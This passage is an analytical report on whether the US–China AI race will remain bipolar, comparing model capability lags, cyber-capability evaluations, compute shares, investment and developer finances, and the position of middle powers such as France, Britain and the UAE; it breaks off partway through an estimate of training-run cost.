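# Whether the US–China AI Race Will Stay a Two-Power Race, and the Role of Other Major Powers

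## What it means to call the AI race bipolar

Almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from the United States and China. The two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such systems and all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls. Scholars of international relations call a field dominated by two states bipolar, and American politicians usually describe the competition in AI as a race. The two countries may continue to dominate AI, but one could fall behind or other states could join them.

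States outside the pair have a practical stake in the answer, because most of them rent their AI. A European bank, for example, sends its requests to a model that runs on an American company's machines, and the American government may be able to make the company cut off the bank's access. David Edelman, a former White House technology official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that fear of such a cutoff dominated the conversations he heard at the Munich Security Conference. The Europeans he heard from also worried about the security risks of relying on Chinese technology instead.

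A government that cuts off access can also restore it to selected customers and ask for something in return. *Sovereign by necessity?* lists limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments, and changes to what a state buys as likely conditions, and notes that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind. A state has some room to bargain when there are two suppliers, but very little when there is only one.

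### The basic terms

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. A country's lag is how long after the leader its developers reach the same level of capability, usually measured in months. If an American model first passed a test in January and a Chinese model passed it in July, the Chinese lag on that test would be six months. If progress speeds up, the difference in what the models can do can grow even while the lag stays at six months.

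Compute is the computing power developers use to train models and run them for customers. It comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, so debates about who can keep up are often about chips, electricity and money.

Developers release models mainly as closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers set during training, on its own machines and sells access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Edelman compares using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and using an open one to having the recipe. Most of the top American models are closed and many of the top Chinese ones are open-weight, as the China specialist Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Open-weight models help a state that fears losing access, because nobody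 can take back a model it has already downloaded. They also create a risk for that state's defenders, because attackers can download the same model and train away its safeguards.

"Middle power" is a looser term, and scholars have never agreed on a definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies it to advanced economies outside the two countries that develop frontier models. Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, uses it more broadly, to include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. The broader usage is more helpful here, so a middle power in this report is any state with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China.

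### Polarity, and how it applies to AI

Polarity is the distribution of power among states. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) calls a system unipolar when one state is so far ahead that others can hardly challenge it, bipolar when two fairly evenly matched states dominate it, and multipolar when three or more states of comparable rank compete. Some scholars quantify polarity by combining military strength, economic output, industrial capacity and population into a single measure of power. A system is then unipolar if one state holds half of the total, bipolar if two states jointly hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more to reach half.

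Those thresholds fit AI badly. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 per cent. By the half-the-total rule, the field is clearly unipolar. Segal still calls it bipolar, and there are two good reasons to agree. First, Chan estimates that China's best models trail the American ones by several months or more, a much smaller gap than a five-to-one disadvantage in chips would suggest. Second, third place is far behind. By Segal's figures for 2024, the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three.

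"Bipolar" has a weaker meaning in AI than it had in the Cold War. It means that two states have far more capability than the rest, but the two need not be roughly equal.

A pole also needs strength in every area. The political scientist Randall Schweller, quoted by the Stimson Center, wrote that top-ranked states need "a complete portfolio of power capabilities". In AI, this portfolio is called the stack, the chain of inputs that runs from chipmaking and energy through data centres and skilled people to the models and their uses. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Johannes Späth (2026) argues that no state other than the US and China can secure independent access to every layer of the stack, however much it spends.

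China's own portfolio is incomplete, however, because its chip factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chan says the workarounds raise costs and ruin many of the chips. A strict reader of Schweller could deny on this ground alone that China is a full pole. Scholars of ordinary polarity also disagree over classification; the Stimson Center found three analyses that each put the world of 1919 in a different category. Tracking the gaps between first and second place and between second and third is probably safer than arguing over the label.

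### Four ways the field could develop

The United States and China could remain the two leading powers. The gap between them would then vary somewhat from one generation of models to the next without any lasting trend, and no developer elsewhere would get as close to the frontier as the second-placed country. Checking this forecast would require tracking the best model from a third country as closely as the best model from China.

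One of the two could instead pull away, which would make the field unipolar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the best-known argument for this the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the number of good human researchers no longer limits the pace. The leader's systems are better at this work than the follower's, so the leader improves faster and even a small gap grows. The follower could also run short of chips or capital and fall behind at an ordinary pace.

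In either case, the sign would be a lag that grows over several generations of models. Public rankings might be slow to show it, because a company whose best model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model to itself for a while.

The field would become multipolar only if developers in at least one more state reached the frontier, or came about as close to it as China has, and stayed there. One impressive model would not be enough, and neither would being based in another country, because a company in Paris or Bangalore might train an excellent model on chips and data centres that a foreign government can withhold. The evidence would have to cover where the inputs come from as well as the test scores.

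The remaining possibility is that the two leaders head blocs of dependent states. Unlike the others, this one concerns how other countries get access to AI, and blocs can form without any change in the distribution of capability. The signs would appear in contracts and agreements, especially in promises to one side not to buy from or work with the other. The Emirati terms are already one such sign, and *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that research collaboration is splitting into two spheres, with Britain and Germany tied closely to the United States and not to China.

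But the same study finds that several European countries keep strong ties to both, and Chan describes developers in Japan, Africa and Silicon Valley who build on Chinese open-weight models. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips can't usefully be assigned to either bloc.

Which of these futures is most likely depends on more basic uncertainties, which Sullivan and Feldman reduce to three in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The first is whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) or level off for a long time. The second is whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy. The third is whether China is really trying to reach the frontier first or plans to imitate later. Fast progress that is hard to copy favours a single leader. If progress levels off and copying is easy, more states can join the race,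 because the frontier they are trying to reach is barely advancing.

### Who expects what

Segal argues that the field is bipolar now and that American strategy should prepare for an uncertain distribution of power later. He writes that the middle powers hope to make the field multipolar by gaining an advantage in some part of the AI stack. He thinks they will never catch up if both frontier models continue to need colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI systems start to improve themselves quickly.

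Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued in a 2026 paper that the race may become multipolar and more fragmented, mainly because of rising defence budgets, governments' wish for suppliers they can trust, and a possible fall in the market value of AI companies, though it calls its conclusions speculative. Späth disagrees, and thinks the other states can only choose between forms of "managed dependency".

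Chatham House and Späth disagree less than they seem to. Chatham House accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier. Its forecast is mostly about the wider AI industry, and it distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, where smaller countries stand a better chance. Späth thinks most states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, as long as open-weight models keep catching up within months. The two disagree about whether a country with a thriving AI industry built on foreign technology counts as a pole. By Schweller's standard it does not, and neither Chatham House nor Späth offers much reason to expect a third state at the frontier soon.

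### Whether there is a race at all

A number of scholars deny that the two states are competing for the same thing, which the discussion so far has assumed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge titled one piece *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially any mental task a human can. In an earlier paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the race to AGI that exists in practice is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

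Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, lays out the evidence, part of which concerns motive. American technology companies have invoked China to win military contracts and to oppose safety laws. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", and one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Evidence of motive cannot show what China is doing, since a company can have an interest in a claim that is true.

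The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, a step that a serious state project to build AGI would need.

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers are racing hard along other lines. His testimony to Congress identifies these as making models cheaper to run, getting people at home and abroad to use them, and building AI into robots, cars and factories. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to necessity. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025.

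The objection can be taken too far. Chan himself says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, so China's supposed strength in putting AI to use is also uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it "far from clear" that the two states are racing, though they specify that they are judging China by its public conduct. They note that Washington has not behaved consistently either, since it has allowed the sale of some powerful chips to China.

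Other analysts describe several races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to equip the security services and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two, one among about five companies and one between the superpowers. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that "race" is the wrong word because the contest has no finish line and the leader's discoveries soon leak to its rivals, but they still describe an ongoing competition between the two countries.

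Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan are right, most of the question about polarity remains, because polarity describes what states can do, not what they are trying to do. China can hold second place, several months behind, without planning to reach AGI first, and a middle power that needs a supplier will still have two to choose from.

A change of policy in Beijing could shorten Chinese developers' lag fairly quickly if they trail because they have put their effort elsewhere, but not if they trail because they lack chips and capital. Chan's evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right.

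The objection also raises the question of who owns the American lead, since "American capability" is shorthand for the capability of a few firms under American law. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government can restrict what the companies sell abroad, but it does not simply command them. When Anthropic, a leading AI developer, fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while still using its model in military operations.

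The value of being first is the frontier premium, the advantage that the best models have over open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Edelman says companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese open models but do so because these cost about 5 per cent as much as the American ones and are good enough for the work. Where the premium is that small, a middle power can do well under any of the four futures. But in cyber defence, where an attacker may have a nearly equal model, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

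Intentions can change as well. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race takes hold. Evidence that Beijing is not trying to reach the frontier first in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about what it will try to do in 2030.

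## How far the United States and China lead today

On broad tests of ability, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months during 2026. Other measures put the two countries almost level. The results differ mostly because the measures count different things.

### Lags in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has the longest record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. The index uses item response theory, a statistical technique from exam design that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. This makes it possible to compare models tested on partly different benchmarks.

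American models held the top score from 2023 to the end of 2025. By Epoch's measure, China lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch defines the lag on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

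A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then drops suddenly, so a figure taken in the week of a big Chinese release will be lower than the average. In April 2026, for example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so the Chinese lag on the day of release was about five months.

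Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones because almost all the leading Chinese models are open. Between January and late May 2026, Epoch found that the best open models were four months behind on average. It uses a more lenient rule here, counting an open model as caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap would be six months.

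The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a simple version of item response theory, in which the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a typical task the American model had more than ten times the odds of succeeding.

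According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 matches American models that are only two months older. The scores on CAISI's nine tests help explain how both claims can be based on real data.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
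| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

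DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by more than thirty points on three tests and by seven or fewer on the other six. It beats Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on four of the nine.

This pattern leaves CAISI open to criticism for its choice of tests. It built two of the three tests that produce the large gaps, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. It also gives equal weight to five subject areas, so the one hacking test counts for as much as the three mathematics contests together. CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score on the hacking test from a subset of the tasks. Anyone who cares mainly about science or mathematics could reasonably put the lag well below eight months.

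CAISI's defence is that it committed to the whole suite before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. A better argument for its estimate is that a contest no longer separates models once several score above 95 per cent, and that developers can train toward public tests but not hidden ones. CAISI considers only PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles uncontaminated, and V4 does badly on both. Epoch AI notes the same tendency in open-weight models generally. An eight-month lag is probably about right for unfamiliar or long-running work but too long for exam questions.

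### The 2.7 per cent gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one, a much more dramatic figure. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The percentage is the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating.

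That percentage means very little because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding a thousand points to every model's rating would reduce the percentage to 1.6 without changing the order or the odds. The 39-point gap is more informative. By the standard chess formula, it means voters would choose the American model about 56 times in a hundred.

The 2.7 per cent gap also can't be compared with the May 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, because the earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores and the later one is a ratio of ratings. The gap narrowed between those dates, but these figures don't show by how much.

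Most people ask chatbots for things that several models now do well, so an Arena voter who sees two good answers has to choose on style or clarity. A model can nearly match the best models on such requests but be far behind them at breaking into a computer network. The Arena result may still be the more useful one for a company that wants a customer-service assistant.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The disagreement grew much sharper after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Within a day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's wider text ranking, and cost 40 per cent less.

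Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps). None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents. The results support the claim that K3 writes code about as well as the leading American models, but not the claim that it equals them overall.

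The same analyst measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, K3 was about a month and a half behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models, which smooth out the sudden drop in the lag when a model is released, gave lags of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 months on the second. K3 did worse in mathematics, and on Epoch's FrontierMath problems it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

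All these figures measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. Estimates of how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level can differ. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, eleven months later. This lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the trend line for American models is steeper, and the projection depends on the trends continuing. Another commentator, thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess, and added that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

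K3 fell furthest short in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the model together before Moonshot released the weights. The first task in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.

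The second task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions available to customers would have helped less with such an attack.

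However, a large gap in scores does not necessarily mean a long lag, because the leaders may have only just pulled ahead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag for slightly older open models in the same month. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. These results, together with those for DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that it could not predict from this whether open models would repeat the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

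Moonshot repeated this with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new and better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. The lag was about four months between releases, or five if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

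This is the best recent evidence that Chinese developers are keeping pace as the frontier advances. It covers only one skill, but K3 was far behind in that skill in July, and AISI designed the tests itself. The result also came even though Moonshot had announced that it removed hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

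Later measures of general ability disagree as much as the earlier ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3 per cent by October, from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Stanford had already put it at 2.7 per cent in March, so the two percentages measure different things. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says China is two to three months behind, while Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, says Chinese models are still weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use.

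By December, the newest American models had advanced the frontier again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points, or about a fifth, below the leading closed models. On a newer measure, the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier American model. An American model can also lag by months. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo took 177 days to match Fable 5.

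Almost all these figures probably understate China's lag, because they date American models from their public release, and companies often have a model for some time before that. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. Epoch also notes that the leading closed developers do not release all their best models. The size of the error is unknown, but Anthropic's example suggests it is at least a few weeks.

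The lag may also grow soon. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions on chips and on learning from American models' outputs. That would still be within the range Epoch recorded between 2023 and 2025.

### The countries in third place

Epoch and CAISI calculate China's lag behind the United States, and Epoch's scores also allow a rough calculation for France. The Paris company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024 with a score of 121. GPT-4 had scored 126 in March 2023, which puts France's lag at thirteen months. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, for a lag of roughly seven months.

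The seven-month gap equals China's average, but it is weak evidence that France is a near-equal because the estimate for Mistral Medium 3 is very uncertain. The model's score could plausibly be as low as 125, which GPT-4 had reached more than two years earlier. France was also behind China. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139 in January 2025, and an Alibaba model had reached 145 by July.

The Emirati record is older. Falcon-40B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in May 2023, scored about 102, far below the 117 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from November 2022. The lag must have been longer than six months, but Epoch's data begin only in January 2023, too late to measure it.

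The clearest evidence on Canadian, South Korean and Indian models is the ranking cited in the first section, in which the top fifty models are all American or Chinese. The ranking doesn't show how many months other countries' models lag behind. The United States and China have also pulled further ahead in the number of notable models they produce. In 2025 the United States produced 50 and China produced 30, twice as many as China had the year before. This evidence doesn't rule out a good model from Canada, South Korea or India, but it does mean that no third country has repeatedly produced models close to the frontier, as China has.

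Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. The laboratory has its headquarters in London, and an earlier version of Epoch's table listed its models as both American and British. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in that table, so by that count Britain was at the frontier in late 2025. Epoch's newer table lists the same models as American only. That makes more sense for a question about national power, because an American company owns the laboratory and supplies its chips.

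### Shares of computing power

The gap is much wider in compute. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated performance. According to Epoch AI's data on chip imports, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has been in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Other estimates of China's share run from about 5 to 15 per cent, partly because some analysts count chips by location and others by ownership. Chips in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, for example, are Malaysian by location but Chinese by ownership. The choice also affects the shares of the United States and the rest of the world, since American companies own many chips abroad. Epoch's figures leave 18 per cent for the rest of the world, more than China has, but a chip in Ireland or Japan may belong to Microsoft or Amazon.

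Import records also miss the chips that smugglers bring into China and those that China makes for itself, so an analyst has to estimate their number or leave them out. Lists of large data centres, such as the one behind Segal's figure of 15 per cent, avoid this problem but include only the sites that researchers know about, and Chinese companies have good reason to keep theirs secret.

Comparisons of computing capacity also depend on the unit used. Some analysts count the electricity that data centres can draw, and others count the calculations that the chips can do. If a Chinese chip uses as much power as an American one but does half as many calculations, the two are equal in megawatts, but the Chinese chip counts for half as much in H100-equivalents. Measuring by power therefore overstates the relative computing capacity of the country with less efficient chips, which is currently China.

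None of these choices changes the ranking. China would have about a fifth of America's compute at 15 per cent, and about a fourteenth at 5 per cent.

### Bipolar by capability, nearly unipolar by compute

These figures confirm Segal's point that the two countries' best models are only months apart, though the United States holds most of the world's compute. A later section explains why a follower can make a lot of progress with fewer chips.

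The quality of a country's best model determines which tasks its AI can do, and compute limits how much of that work it can do at once. If both countries had equally good and efficient models and used all their chips to run them, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. scaling01 argues that in an open conflict, the number of copies and their speed might matter more than a few months' difference in quality. Compute also limits how many experiments researchers can run to build the next model, so the current gap in compute could affect the future lag between the two countries' best models.

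Some uses of AI need little compute. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42. A criminal group or a small state's intelligence service can afford that, and America's share of the world's chips does little to stop them. But a government that wants AI assistants for millions of civil servants needs a great many chips every day, and most of those are American.

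## Money and skilled people

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, partly because of export controls and partly because American companies spend far more on chips. Customers and investors fund that spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. The same money hires the researchers who decide how to use the chips. Investors speed up the loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

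### The loop and the states outside it

The loop ran very fast in 2026. OpenAI's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in the twelve months to August, reaching more than $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Much of the money went into compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

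A Spanish company whose model was a year behind the frontier would struggle to find customers, because businesses that want the best model will pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and those that want a cheap one can download a Chinese model. With few sales, it would have trouble raising the money to reserve chips on the scale its rivals do. Its best researchers could also earn more and run bigger experiments elsewhere.

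A government can replace the missing revenue, but the bill keeps growing. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You). If that continued, a subsidy that covered a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill this year would cover only a fortieth of it next year.

Companies have entered the loop late, but usually with profits from another business. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg tried to help Meta catch up in 2025 by offering top researchers enormous pay packages and promising them "industry-leading levels of compute." Meta used its advertising profits to buy the chips. Alibaba can do something similar in China, but few technology companies in other countries have profits on that scale.

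### Investment by country

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon, for instance, attributes most but not all of its $220 billion to its cloud division. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending by all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of American GDP.

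Comparisons between countries more often use private investment, where the American advantage looks overwhelming. The Next Web reports that Stanford's AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio a year earlier was nearly 12 to 1. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that investors put $9.3 billion into Chinese AI and $4.5 billion into British AI in 2024.

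These figures probably understate China's spending by a lot. Stanford itself warns that they leave out the guidance funds and other vehicles through which the Chinese state invests. CFR cites an estimate that Beijing spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined. If a third of that went to AI, the state was adding about $30 billion a year, and the American advantage would shrink to about 7 to 1.

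Private investment figures also seem to leave out most of what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba's three-year plan, worth about $53 billion, averages almost $18 billion a year, more than Stanford's total for all of China. But including corporate spending on both sides wouldn't narrow the gap between the countries, since the four American companies alone are spending about forty times Alibaba's yearly average.

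These ratios are a limited guide to the strength of a country's AI developers. In 2024 Britain attracted half as much private investment as China, but it has no independently owned developer close to China's best.

### What Chinese developers earn

China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Companies that only develop models earn much less. Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, You and Bye found no such company, in China or elsewhere, with a revenue run rate above $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

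Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI compared these accounts with press reports of Anthropic's finances. The periods covered differ in length, so the last row is the easiest to compare.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
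| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Expenses per dollar of revenue | $2.20 | $5.90 | $11.60 |

Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax all lost money, but Anthropic's revenue covered nearly half its costs, while Z.ai's covered less than a tenth. At a yearly rate, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much as Z.ai on compute for research and training, and over twenty times as much as MiniMax.

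Chinese developers earn little partly because they charge little. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes companies that attract users with free or very cheap services and make money through cloud platforms and project contracts. American developers rely more on subscriptions and on charging other businesses for access. Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to charge high prices, because any cloud company can then run the model and sell access to it.

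China's loop therefore depends much less on AI sales than the American one does. Much of the money comes from the state, the stock market and the profits of large technology companies. A middle power could in principle copy this, but it would need companies or public funds of comparable size.

### One company's spending and five national economies

Alphabet expects to make capital investments of $195–205 billion in 2026, and told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. The table compares $200 billion with the rounded 2025 GDP of five middle powers. The last column does the same for the $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026.

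| Country | Approximate GDP | Alphabet's $200 billion as a share | Anthropic's $40 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| India | $4.1 trillion | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.57 trillion | 35% | 7.0% |

$200 billion is well under 1 per cent of US GDP, and Alphabet is one of several companies spending on this scale.

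A newcomer would not need to spend as much as Alphabet, however, because about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of the total. Anthropic is a better comparison because it rents most of its compute. Germany, Japan or India could rent as much compute as Anthropic uses for about 1 per cent of GDP, a huge sum for a research programme but one that a large state could conceivably afford.

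A government would find it harder to keep paying for compute. Anthropic's revenue appears to cover its compute bill, but a government whose model had few customers would have to pay the whole bill from taxes, then several times as much the next year. Owning the data centres would not avoid this problem, since Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

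### The cost of a training run and the cost of research

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This seems at first to undermine the above account of the barrier.

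The cost of a run that size is easy to estimate. An H100 chip has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If developers get 40 per cent of that in practice, the run needs

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

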